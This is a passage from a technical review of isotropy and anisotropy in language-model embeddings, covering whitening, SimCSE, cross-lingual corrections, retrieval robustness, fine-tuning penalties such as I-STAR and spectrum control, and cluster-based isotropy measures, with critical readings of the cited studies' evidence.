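In the unsupervised version, the matching vector comes from the same sentence. The model processes the sentence twice with dropout, a standard training technique that sets a random tenth of the network's internal values to zero, so the two vectors differ slightly. In the supervised version, which uses NLI data, the match is a sentence that follows from the first, and a sentence that contradicts the first is an especially difficult non-match.

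With the small BERT, the unsupervised version averages 76.3 over the seven STS tests and the supervised version 81.6. Gao, Yao and Chen note that researchers calculate STS scores in different ways, so the comparison with the table is approximate, but the lead over whitening is large. Whitening also helps less once a model has learned to compare sentences. In Su and colleagues' tests, it raised the average score of a BERT already fine-tuned on NLI from 75.0 to 76.6.

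Gao, Yao and Chen attribute part of SimCSE's success to isotropy. For m vectors of length 1, they show that the part of the loss that pushes sentences apart is at least

(1/τm²) Σ_i Σ_j h_i·h_j.

Like average cosine, this lower bound depends only on the mean offset. Gao, Yao and Chen present the result as a flattening of the singular values, which is compatible because a shift away from the origin produces one very large singular value in uncentred vectors. But the bound does not imply equal variance around the mean.

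The experiments in SimCSE show that spreading the vectors out is not enough to produce good sentence vectors. They varied the dropout and tracked "uniformity", a measure of how evenly the vectors cover the sphere. Uniformity improved greatly in every version, but scores on the STS-B development set differed widely. The standard method scored 82.5, a version without dropout scored 71.1, and a version that applied identical dropout to both copies of each sentence scored only 43.6. In the two weaker versions, the vectors of sentences with similar meanings drifted apart as the whole set spread out.

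Contrastive training is now the usual way to make embedding models, the encoders used for search and comparison. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) describe the current practice in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*. Developers start from a large language model such as Qwen or Mistral and typically use the last token's hidden state as the vector for the whole text. They train the model contrastively, often guided by a stronger model's relevance judgements. Many models also expect a description of the task before each query.

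### Similarity across languages

Corrections can produce even larger gains when the two sentences are in different languages. In *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space*, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) used a version of BERT trained on 104 languages. They divided its token vectors into 20 clusters, then subtracted each cluster's mean and deleted its seven widest directions.

They fitted the correction in two ways, either to each test's own sentences or only to an English test whose clusters and directions they then reused. Each cell in the table gives the STS score, then the partition score.

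| Test | Uncorrected | Fitted to the test itself | Fitted to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic–English | 14.6 (0.0004) | 35.1 (0.833) | 34.7 (0.197) |
| Spanish–English | 20.2 (0.0001) | 46.9 (0.841) | 48.2 (0.153) |
| Spanish–English, translation data | 20.2 (0.002) | 14.0 (0.752) | 16.3 (0.020) |
| Arabic–Arabic | 46.9 (0.006) | 61.0 (0.820) | 55.8 (0.015) |
| Spanish–Spanish | 63.9 (0.0001) | 73.6 (0.834) | 70.2 (0.084) |

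The choice of which directions to delete seems to matter most, although Rajaee and Pilehvar conclude that greater isotropy improves performance. The correction fitted to English left the vectors much less isotropic than the other correction did, yet it performed slightly better on the first Spanish–English test and almost as well on the Arabic–English test. Rajaee and Pilehvar also found that the widest directions in all three languages encode word frequency and separate function words and punctuation from other tokens.

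In the third row, the vectors became more isotropic and the score fell. The size of the drop is uncertain because the paper lists the same uncorrected score, 20.21, for both Spanish–English tests, which could be a copying error.

### Search

In dense retrieval, a search engine turns the query and the documents into vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *Generative or Contrastive?* (2022) warns that a good score on semantic textual similarity (STS) does not necessarily mean good retrieval.

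Some direct evidence suggests that whitening helps. *Hierarchical Semantic Retrieval with Cobweb* (2025) tested a system that arranges documents in a tree and searches it branch by branch. Whitening improved the system's results with three embedding models on two datasets. It also improved ordinary dot-product search when the embeddings were anisotropic.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested whether geometry predicts how much the quality of current retrievers' top ten results falls when a query contains misspellings, synonyms or other changes. Across seven retrievers, a higher average cosine went with a larger fall. For misspellings, the correlation was 0.92 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on MS MARCO and 0.75 on HotpotQA, three public collections of questions. For synonyms, it was 0.85, 0.97 and 0.71. IsoScore had no consistent relationship with the size of the fall for any kind of change.

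These correlations are high, but they come from a very small sample and were picked from 36 that the study calculated. The retrievers also differ in size, training data and design, any of which could affect both geometry and robustness.

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model for search, with and without a penalty on the cosines between document vectors. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the penalty lowered the average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14. Search quality was 35.5 out of 100 in both cases, and the model became no more robust overall. The experiment covers only one small model, but it suggests that a high average cosine can accompany fragile search without causing it.

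### What causes the gains

Each successful correction changes several things at once. Whitening removes the mean and equalises the variance. It also reduces the influence of the directions with the most variance, whatever they encode. Deleting those directions also makes the remaining variance more even.

Li, Zhou and colleagues came closest to separating these effects by applying simpler corrections to BERT's last layer and testing them on STS-B. Standardising subtracts the mean and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which leaves correlations between coordinates in place.

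| Correction | STS-B |
|---|---|
| None | 47.3 |
| Delete the top direction | 51.8 |
| Standardise | 55.5 |
| Delete the top 10 directions | 60.4 |
| Standardise and delete the top 6 directions | 63.5 |
| Flow | 65.6 |

The flow gains 18 points. Standardising removes the mean offset completely but gains less than half as much, so the offset is only part of the problem. Deleting ten directions gains 13 points, and combining the two methods gains 16. Everything else the flow does, including spreading variance evenly over the several hundred narrower directions, therefore adds only about 2 points.

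This comparison covers one model and one test, and Li, Zhou and colleagues chose the number of deleted directions that worked best on validation data. Deleting directions can also remove part of the mean, so the two effects still overlap.

The shortened vectors of Su and colleagues also count against equal variance as the main cause. However many whitened coordinates are kept, the vectors have a mean of zero and equal variance in every remaining direction, so they are perfectly isotropic on the sentences used for fitting. Yet the SICK-R score rises from 60.6 with all 768 coordinates to 63.7 with the first 67, and the score on the 2016 STS test rises from 72.2 to 74.6 when 249 remain. The number of coordinates should hardly matter if isotropy determined quality. Dropping coordinates probably helps because full whitening gives the narrowest directions, which may be mostly noise, as much weight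 as the rest.

Su and colleagues shrink the directions in which the vectors vary most, while Mu and Viswanath remove them. Both methods work, and both prevent a few directions from dominating every comparison between vectors.

The corrections appear to help because those directions encode things that people ignore when they rate meaning, possibly including word frequency and wording. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared similarity scores with edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one sentence into another. "I like this restaurant" and "I dislike this restaurant" are close by this measure but opposite in meaning. The correlation with edit distance was −0.50 for BERT's raw cosines, −0.25 for human ratings and −0.28 after the flow. The correction brought BERT's dependence on wording almost down to the human level.

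A direction can also encode what all the sentences in a dataset share. Mu and Viswanath suggest that the top direction of a set of headlines may reflect that they are news, which does not help distinguish one headline from another. This could explain why corrections work better when fitted to the test sentences. However, those corrections also make the test vectors more isotropic, which could explain the improvement instead.

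### A direct test on document clustering

If isotropy itself improved vectors, more isotropic vectors should do better whichever method produced them. Ait-Saada and Nadif tested this by sorting documents into topics. They used five collections, including BBC news stories and DBpedia entries, each with 2,225 to 12,000 documents on 3 to 14 topics.

The 80 BERT and RoBERTa cases that they used to compare isotropy measures cover four treatments of the document vectors:

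- the raw vectors;
- principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the ten widest directions;
- whitened PCA, which also rescales those ten directions to equal variance; and
- UMAP, a nonlinear method that compresses the vectors to ten dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours together.

In each case, Ait-Saada and Nadif clustered the documents without using their topics, then measured how well the clusters matched the real topics. They used k-means, which groups vectors by distance, and spherical k-means, which groups them by angle and should work less well than k-means when the vectors lie in a narrow cone.

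Whitened PCA, the most isotropic treatment, gave better clusters than the raw vectors, as the usual theory predicts, but the other treatments did not fit that theory. PCA always lowered isotropy, as measured by average cosine, yet clustering stayed about as good as with the raw vectors. UMAP lowered isotropy in most cases and still gave better clusters than whitening. Averaging all layers instead of using only the last also lowered isotropy and improved the results.

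Over all 80 cases, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. This held for several measures of isotropy and for both clustering algorithms.

The experiment shows that good clusters do not require isotropic vectors, but isotropy could still have an effect when everything else stays the same. UMAP is designed to preserve neighbourhoods, which helps clustering for reasons unrelated to isotropy and could hide a benefit from isotropy elsewhere. The correlations also pool collections of very different difficulty. A true correlation of about 0.2 could easily go unnoticed even with 80 independent cases, and these cases are not independent because they reuse the same documents and models.

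Ordinary k-means, one of the two algorithms tested, could not have detected harm from a mean offset because it depends only on distances between vectors, which stay the same when every vector moves by the same amount. The angle-based algorithm is a better test of an offset, and its results also showed no relationship.

The treatments also differ from those in the STS studies. All of them, apart from leaving the vectors raw, reduce the data to ten dimensions. The formula for whitened PCA also does not subtract the mean, a step in ordinary PCA that would normally bring the average cosine close to 0. Leaving it out probably explains why PCA made the vectors less isotropic here.

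Clustering is also a less demanding test of the vectors than STS. A clustering algorithm only has to group documents by topic, while an STS score depends on the exact order of similarities, including those between pairs that are only partly related. A correction could improve that order without moving any document to a different group. Ait-Saada and Nadif limit their conclusion to clustering, and they list retrieval, anomaly detection and languages other than English as areas that still need testing.

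## Changing isotropy during fine-tuning

To test whether anisotropy makes a model itself give worse answers, researchers change isotropy during fine-tuning and then measure how well the model does the task. Correcting a finished model's vectors cannot show whether anisotropy has this effect.

Most of these experiments use fine-tuning. A pretrained model gets a small new output layer, with one score for each possible answer, and trains for a few passes on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The experiments add a second term to the usual loss:

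total loss = task loss + λ × penalty.

If the penalty is large when the vectors are anisotropic, a positive λ pushes the model towards isotropy and a negative λ pushes it away. The data and starting weights can stay the same, so the comparison is cleaner than one between separately trained models.

### Three penalties

Cosine regularisation is the penalty that Gao and colleagues used against representation degeneration. For M vectors scaled to unit length, û₁ to û_M, it is

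penalty = (1/M²) Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} û_i·û_j.

Gao and colleagues applied cosine regularisation to token vectors, and later studies extended it to hidden states. Like average cosine, the penalty detects a mean offset but not unequal variance. Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that cosine regularisation is not enough to rule out degeneration.

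Spectrum control, which Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Neural Language Generation with Spectrum Control*, acts on the singular values of the unembedding matrix. The model learns the matrix in factored form, W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. The penalty pulls these towards a curve chosen in advance, which falls either polynomially or exponentially:

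penalty = Σ_k (σ_k − c₁k^(−γ))²  or  penalty = Σ_k (σ_k − c₁exp(−c₂k^γ))².

The constants c₁, c₂ and γ set the height and steepness of the curve. With the polynomial version and γ = 1, for example, the tenth singular value should be a tenth of the first. The aim is a slower decline, not perfect isotropy. Wang and colleagues derived an error bound in which a flatter curve lets the model fit its training data better but widens the gap between its error on training data and its error on new data.

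The third penalty, I-STAR, comes from Rudman and Eickhoff and uses their IsoScore\*, the version of IsoScore that remains stable on small batches:

penalty = 1 − IsoScore\*.

They calculate it from the hidden states of all layers pooled together. It responds to unequal variance and ignores the mean, the opposite of cosine regularisation.

The early results were encouraging. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Spectrum control lowered its perplexity by 2.3 to 2.9, depending on the set-up, and beat cosine regularisation by 0.3 to 1.5. Cosine regularisation alone therefore lowered perplexity by 0.8 to 2.0. On the larger WikiText-103, spectrum control lowered a transformer's perplexity by 0.8, and a smaller version's by 0.9. It also raised a German–English translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations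 on a scale from 0 to 100, by almost 1.5 points.

Wang and colleagues trained these models from scratch and searched over several penalty strengths. Other researchers who added the same penalties to already trained models did not see the same gains.

### Corrections that did nothing or did harm

Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021), in *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language understanding tasks. They compared ordinary fine-tuning to fine-tuning with cosine regularisation or either form of spectrum control, and for BERT also with a normalising flow like the one in BERT-flow. Each result is an average of three runs.

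Corrected models did about as well as uncorrected ones or worse in 98 of 100 comparisons. They did significantly better in the other two, but chance alone would produce two or three such results. One of the two was on WNLI, a tiny test of what pronouns refer to, where RoBERTa with spectrum control scored 57.3%. A model that always gives the more common answer scores 56.3%.

Results were similar for translation and summarisation. The table covers multilingual BART (a translation model) and BART (its English counterpart). ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with human summaries.

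| Correction | English–Romanian BLEU | Partition score | German–English BLEU | Summarisation ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.15 | 0.88 | 22.81 | 38.21 |
| Cosine regularisation | 26.07 | 0.88 | 23.03 | 38.21 |
| Spectrum control, polynomial | 22.94 | 1.00 | 16.27 | 37.36 |
| Spectrum control, exponential | 22.92 | 1.00 | 16.24 | 37.43 |

Ding and colleagues concluded that isotropy and performance are negatively related, and they advise against correcting anisotropy in transformers to improve performance. Their advice is reasonable, but the evidence that isotropy harmed performance is weak.

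Cosine regularisation did not change the partition score, so its null results cannot show what more isotropy would do. Spectrum control did change the score, but it also broke some of the models. With both versions of it, all three encoders scored 0 on CoLA, a test of grammaticality, and had no valid score on STS-B because they gave the same answer for every example. On MRPC, a paraphrase test, they scored exactly 81.22 in every run, which is what a model gets by always answering "paraphrase". A penalty that is much too strong would have this effect whatever it penalised, and Ding and colleagues report no search over penalty strengths. Their fine-tuning was also fragile without any penalty. DistilBERT averaged 23.6 on STS-B with a standard deviation of 41.1, which suggests that one run worked and two failed.

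The GLUE isotropy scores suggest another problem, which is that spectrum control acted on the new output layer, with one vector per label, and not on a table of token vectors. The scores hardly differ between the three uncorrected encoders but vary with the number of outputs in the task. They are 0.91 or 0.92 with two labels, 0.93 with three and 0.95 when the output is a single number. Two or three vectors cannot spread evenly over 768 dimensions, and forcing them to a preset size could by itself stop a model from telling the labels apart.

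No model collapsed in the translation experiment, and the drop of more than three BLEU points was far larger than the variation between runs. But spectrum control fixes the size of the singular values as well as their ratios, so it may have reached a partition score of 1.00 just by shortening the token vectors. Ding and colleagues don't report vector lengths.

The paper's isotropy figures are also inconsistent. Besides the partition score, it reports the standard deviation of the partition function across directions, divided by the mean. If the function's smallest value is 88% of its largest, this ratio cannot exceed about 0.06, but the paper reports 0.60.

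### Lowering isotropy on purpose

Rudman and Eickhoff ran the more informative experiment because they both increased and decreased isotropy. They fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) on nine tasks, with λ set to −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5, and averaged each result over five runs. In all 27 combinations of model and task, the best λ was negative, which means less isotropy.

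The table shows how far the best I-STAR setting was above or below ordinary fine-tuning, in points.

| Task | ALBERT | BERT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 0.00 | +0.25 | +0.06 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | +0.79 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | +1.13 | +0.02 | −1.15 |
| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | +1.22 | +0.29 | +1.23 |
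| MRPC (paraphrases) | +0.88 | +0.25 | +0.49 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | −0.01 | −0.08 | +0.10 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | +0.66 | +0.38 | −0.13 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | −0.16 | +0.29 | +0.53 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | +0.01 | +0.74 | +0.46 |

Scores were higher with lower isotropy in 21 cases, equal in one and lower in five. But the average gain was only 0.35 points, and 10 of the 21 gains were smaller than the standard deviation between runs, including BERT's rise on RTE from 62.24 to 62.53. The largest loss, DistilBERT's fall on QNLI from 87.40 to 86.25, was well above the standard deviation.

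Tuning could account for much of the average gain. Rudman and Eickhoff tuned the batch size, learning rate and number of passes for both methods, but for I-STAR they also tried six values of λ and four of ζ, the setting that stabilises the isotropy estimate, which makes 24 versions of the penalty. Even if all 24 were equally good, the best would typically score about 0.3 points higher by chance on tasks as noisy as these. This assumes that they picked the best version from the same runs they reported; with fresh runs the advantage would be smaller.

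All 27 winning values of λ were negative, which is unlikely to be luck. If the sign made no difference, about half would have been positive. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pushing these models towards isotropy is worse than pushing them away from it, but much weaker evidence that pushing them away is better than leaving them alone. In 19 of the 27 cases, the winning value was −1, the mildest negative setting available.

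The way the penalty is computed can also affect performance more than adding the penalty does. On RTE, ALBERT scored 3.9 points lower and BERT 6.2 points lower with the unstabilised isotropy score (ζ = 0) than with the best value of ζ. These drops are several times what either model gained from I-STAR.

A positive λ mainly changed the early layers, and the later ones stayed highly anisotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff take this as a sign that the last layers, where the model makes its decision, need anisotropy. It also means that the experiment didn't show how a model with isotropic last layers would perform.

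Cosine regularisation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of the 27 cases. With λ = 1, it brought the mean of the last layer's vectors close to zero, mostly by changing a single coordinate, and with λ = −1 it moved the mean further away. After training with λ = 1 on SST-2, the three models had IsoScore\* values of 0.004 to 0.007, equivalent to using about 4 to 6 of 768 dimensions. The penalty's poor results are therefore evidence against forcing the mean towards zero, not against equalising variance. The comparison with I-STAR is uneven because Rudman and Eickhoff used a single strength for the cosine penalty.

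They acknowledge that a study of fine-tuning may not settle whether isotropy is harmful in general. Fine-tuning gives a model few steps to rearrange vectors it learned over a long pretraining run, so some of the harm attributed to isotropy could come from the rearrangement. All three models are also small encoders, which read a whole text and classify it, whereas most current language models generate text.

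### Intrinsic dimension

Rudman and Eickhoff explain their result partly through intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape the data form. A thread has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even when it curls through a room, and a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 even when it is crumpled.

Intrinsic dimension is different from isotropy. Points spaced evenly around a circle have equal variance in every direction in the plane, so they are perfectly isotropic, but their intrinsic dimension is 1 because one angle locates each point.

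Rudman and Eickhoff estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN, which compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with its distance to the second nearest, r₂. If the points are spread evenly over a small region with D dimensions, then

probability that r₂/r₁ exceeds x = x^(−D).

In two dimensions, a quarter of points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. We can therefore estimate the dimension D from the observed ratios of these distances.

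In the fine-tuned models, a positive λ raised the estimated intrinsic dimension of the sentence vectors and a negative λ lowered it. Earlier studies, many of them outside language processing, had found that neural networks that compress their data into fewer dimensions in the later layers tend to perform better. Rudman and Eickhoff conclude that anisotropy helps because it allows this compression.

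The explanation fits the results, but I-STAR changed isotropy and intrinsic dimension together, so either could be responsible for the scores. The earlier link between compression and performance is also a correlation. "Stable Anisotropic Regularization" also cites the cluster argument of Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh.

### Raising isotropy within each class

Kudrjashov, Karpik and Klyshinsky (2025), in *Shrink the Longest*, report the opposite result, with more isotropy and slightly better scores. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MRPC and CoLA, with five runs each. They applied their penalty separately to the examples of each class because they reasoned that applying it to all examples at once would push the classes towards each other.

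The penalty works on the final vectors of the examples in a batch. It joins the vectors of one class into a tree with the shortest possible total length. If link i has length l_i and p_i is its share of the total, training tries to raise the entropy

−Σ p_i log p_i,

which is highest when all links are equally long. The main version first discards links that an existing algorithm classifies as noise, and a simpler version keeps them all.

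Each cell in the table gives the values for no penalty, the main version and the simpler version. The first column of results shows the share of variance along the widest direction. The scores use each task's usual measure, on a scale up to 1.

| Model and task | Share of variance along widest direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, MRPC | 0.733, 0.483, 0.576 | 0.892, 0.889, 0.892 |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.832, 0.611, 0.686 | 0.908, 0.911, 0.908 |
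| BERT, CoLA | 0.660, 0.468, 0.478 | 0.575, 0.588, 0.572 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.700, 0.512, 0.510 | 0.608, 0.609, 0.609 |

Both versions spread the variance much more evenly, and neither did serious damage, which is evidence that classifiers don't need all of their anisotropy. Almost all the evidence for a benefit is BERT's rise from 0.575 to 0.588 on CoLA with the main version. Greater isotropy does not explain that rise well, because the simpler version made the same model almost as isotropic and scored 0.572. Something else about the main version must have produced the gain, perhaps the choice of which links to even out.

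The findings of Kudrjashov and colleagues can be right alongside those of Rudman and Eickhoff, because the two studies used different penalties. Kudrjashov and colleagues' penalty evened out the final vectors within each class, while Rudman and Eickhoff's acted on all tokens in all layers without regard to class. Both studies also found large changes in geometry but only small changes in score.

### Tests on models that generate text

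The newer experiments use decoders, the type of model that generates text one token at a time. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, report the best results so far for spreading vectors out. For tokens i and j in the same text, with an angle θ_ij between their hidden states, their penalty is

log Σ_{i≠j} exp(−θ_ij / (πτ)),

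where τ is a constant. With τ = 1, the average exponential is 1 if all vectors point the same way, about 0.68 if half point one way and half the opposite way, and about 0.61 if nearly all pairs are at right angles. The penalty thus responds mostly to a mean offset, but also to some extent to unequal variance.

Liu and colleagues trained two GPT-2 and two Qwen3 models for another 200 million tokens, with three runs per setting, and tested them on ten benchmarks. Average scores were higher with the penalty than after the same extra training without it, by 0.7 and 0.8 points for the GPT-2 models and by 1.5 and 1.1 points for the Qwen3 models. All seven settings they tried on the smaller GPT-2 model beat training without the penalty, so tuning doesn't explain the GPT-2 result.

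It is less clear whether the wider angles caused the gains. Periodically resetting the token embeddings, which does not target angles, produced more than half the gain of the dispersion penalty in the smaller model of each family, but lowered the average in the two larger models.

Liu and colleagues also trained a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model from scratch on 156 billion tokens, with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the average score across ten benchmarks rose from 34.8 to 36.0, but four of the ten scores fell, and TruthfulQA alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.5, as they would be if each benchmark had 200 questions. If so, differences of three or four points on a single benchmark are within sampling error. Each version was also trained only once.

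*The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* covers more models and finds much less. It tests cosine regularisation and I-STAR in continued pretraining, which here means training existing models further on ordinary text in ten African languages. It uses nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The study applies both penalties to the last layer only, and both change the geometry as intended. Cosine regularisation lowers the average cosine and hardly affects IsoScore, while I-STAR raises IsoScore and hardly affects the cosine. The two kinds of anisotropy can therefore be changed separately in decoders as well.

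Neither change affects performance much. Compared with ordinary continued pretraining, cosine regularisation changed the average score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points, and I-STAR by between −0.2 and +0.1. The study points to small gains from cosine regularisation in models with at least 4 billion parameters, but Qwen3-4B lost 0.1 points. The clearest example is Qwen3-8B, where the penalty lowered the average cosine by 0.69, a large change given that the maximum is 1, and the score rose from 25.2 to 25.3.

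The study also tried negative values of λ while choosing its settings and found no benefit. Rudman and Eickhoff's result therefore did not hold for this kind of training, at least in the last layer. The search covered only three languages and one task, so it would have missed a small effect.

Developers of embedding models still have a reason to want isotropy, because users compare the vectors directly. *REZE* (2026) introduced a method for adapting these models to specialist fields. Compared with standard training, it raised IsoScore more than threefold on finance and code benchmarks and more than twofold on chemistry.

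For models that reason in text, Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* that fine-tuning should work around anisotropy instead of removing it. They identified the roughly 5% of coordinates whose average value is unusually far from zero. Removing these raised perplexity from 10 to over a million, while removing the same number of random coordinates raised it only to 35. They conclude that the anisotropic coordinates keep the text coherent and that learning to reason happens mainly in the others.

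They then froze the model and used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train one multiplier for each coordinate in each layer. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 70.0% to 79.5%, compared with 77.2% when the same reinforcement learning changed all the weights. Training only the multipliers of the less anisotropic coordinates worked nearly as well, so a model can improve a good deal at reasoning without changing the multipliers of its most anisotropic coordinates.

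The removal test shows that the model depends on those coordinates, but not that it benefits from their large size. In a model that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length, removing coordinates that held 99% of a vector's squared length would make all the others ten times larger, and this change alone could ruin the predictions. Removing random coordinates changes the others much less, because random coordinates hold much less of the length. Replacing each large coordinate with its average value would be a fairer test, because it would remove the information the coordinate carries while leaving the vector's scale almost unchanged.

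## Isotropy inside clusters, and whether clusters and isotropy can coexist

Most measurements of anisotropy treat all the hidden states in a layer as one cloud. If the cloud consists of several separate clusters, its overall shape depends mainly on where those clusters lie, and each cluster could be isotropic even if the whole cloud is not. Some researchers have therefore measured isotropy inside each cluster. Others argue that vectors cannot both form tight clusters and be isotropic.

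### Centring each cluster

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found it surprising that language models work so well when most of their vectors are so similar. They identified isolated clusters among the hidden states and argued that the vectors are isotropic within them. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the vectors into k clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
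2. Subtract each cluster's mean from the vectors in that cluster.
3. Average the cosine similarity over random pairs from the same cluster, then over all clusters.

A common way to choose k is the silhouette score. If a vector's average distance to the rest of its own cluster is a, and its average distance to the nearest other cluster is b, then

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b).

A score near 1 means that clusters are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap.

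Subtracting each cluster's mean lowers the average cosine, as an example with two small round clusters of points in the plane shows. If the clusters are centred at (10, 1) and (10, −1), all the points lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, so the average cosine is nearly 1. Subtracting the means centres both clusters on the origin, and the average cosine drops to about 0. Cai and colleagues saw such a drop in real models. Ding and colleagues took this drop as a sign that transformers already make good use of their space, which would explain why correcting for anisotropy brings no benefit.

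But a low cosine after centring says little about a cluster's shape. Centred vectors x₁, …, x_n add up to zero, so

Σ_{i≠j} x_i·x_j = −Σ_i ‖x_i‖².

If the vectors in a centred cluster are equally long, the average cosine between them is exactly −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of vectors. For a cluster of 1,000 vectors this is about −0.001, whatever the cluster's shape. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves this identity and uses it to withdraw some of Abrahao's earlier evidence about the geometry of language models. Real vectors differ in length, so their average can deviate from this value, but most centred clusters would still produce an average near 0.

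Cai and colleagues also found low-dimensional manifolds, shapes such as curved threads or sheets, in the hidden states. A cluster close to a flat sheet has almost no spread in most directions, so it is strongly anisotropic in the statistical sense even if its average cosine is 0. But a manifold that curls through many dimensions could have fairly equal variance across them.

When neighbouring token embeddings vary along only a few directions, the tokens may be related in meaning. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) took the 1,200 nearest neighbours of each token in GPT-2 medium's embedding matrix and counted the principal directions needed to account for 95% of their variance. Tokens with low counts tended to have neighbours related in meaning, while those with high counts had a more random mixture. The paper measured token embeddings rather than hidden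 states, but the result suggests that uneven spread inside a group is not necessarily a defect.

In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the cluster method to transformers that forecast numerical data. They concluded that a within-cluster cosine near 0 indicates reliable forecasts. In one of their experiments, a simple linear series gave a cosine of 0.000002 and a very small error, while a random series gave 0.12 and a much larger error. Random series are harder to forecast whatever the geometry, so this comparison does not show that isotropy caused the smaller error.

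### Why GPT-2 gave two different answers

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, also centred each cluster, but measured the result with the partition score. The table gives their scores for token vectors from the STS-B development set. A score of 1 means the vectors are isotropic.

| Treatment | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
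| None | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| Centre the whole set | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Centre 3 clusters | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| Centre 9 clusters | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| Centre 20 clusters | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

BERT and RoBERTa became much more isotropic, but GPT-2's isotropy stayed close to 0, which contradicts Cai and colleagues' finding. Rajaee and Pilehvar suggest that the choice of measure explains the contradiction. In their plot, GPT-2's vectors still lie along a line after cluster centring. Vectors along a line centred on the origin have an average cosine of about 0, even though they are far from isotropic.

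IsoScore supports this explanation. Rudman and colleagues repeated Cai and colleagues' set-up on Wikipedia text and wrote that GPT-2's vectors do not use even one dimension uniformly. The participation ratio behind IsoScore can't fall below 1, so this is best read as one direction having nearly all the variance. They measured the whole set of vectors together, without separating it into clusters.

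However, the partition score probably exaggerates the gap between the models, because it depends on vector length. In another experiment by Rajaee and Pilehvar, two occurrences of the same verb were about 49 units apart in GPT-2, 14 in BERT and 6 in RoBERTa. The models with larger distances have lower isotropy in the last row of the table. Centring the whole set also lowered GPT-2's score, although centring cannot change the shape of a cloud of vectors.

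The score also depends on the choice of tokens. For a collection of verbs, GPT-2's uncorrected partition score was 0.00002, almost the same as BERT's. Most of the extreme value on the STS-B sentences may therefore come from other tokens. The first token of each sentence is a likely source, because it often has massive activations and is rarely a verb. Rajaee and Pilehvar did not test this, and the two experiments also used different texts.

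Rising isotropy scores also don't prove that BERT and RoBERTa have natural clusters. K-means divides any cloud of points into k pieces, and it tends to cut across the widest directions. If points lie evenly along a line and k-means cuts it into 20 equal segments, centring each segment reduces the variance along the line by a factor of 400. A stretched cloud with no clusters therefore becomes much more isotropic.

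Abrahao made a related check on 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families. K-means separated the models' vectors far better than a random division did, but they scored only 1.1 to 1.75 times higher than structureless Gaussian clouds with the same covariance. This comparison is strict, because real groups help to determine the covariance that the artificial clouds share. The groups k-means found in the real vectors were fairly stable when it started from different random centres, and they partly matched parts of speech, so they are not purely an artefact of the algorithm.

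### Removing directions cluster by cluster

Rajaee and Pilehvar then removed the directions in which each centred cluster varied most, as they also did for multilingual BERT. Unlike Mu and Viswanath's method, this correction can remove different directions from punctuation than from verbs.

They compared the two methods on seven STS tests. Each table cell gives the STS-B score, then the average over all seven.

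| Model | Uncorrected | Same directions for all vectors | Separate directions for each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24.8 (35.7) | 55.7 (59.2) | 62.3 (61.8) |
| BERT | 47.4 (56.4) | 65.5 (63.9) | 66.0 (65.9) |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 (52.8) | 70.1 (65.4) | 71.4 (67.2) |

The global correction produces most of the gain. Clustering adds another 2 to 3 points on average, but on STS-B it adds 6.6 points for GPT-2 and only 0.5 for BERT. Rajaee and Pilehvar tuned both methods on the STS-B development set, and the cluster method has one more setting to tune, which may account for a little of its advantage.

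Subtracting cluster means also centers every cluster on the same point, so a vector no longer shows directly which cluster it came from. For example, a comma and a noun that were far apart can end up close together. The method therefore gains isotropy partly by erasing the clusters, which is different from finding isotropy in a space that keeps them.

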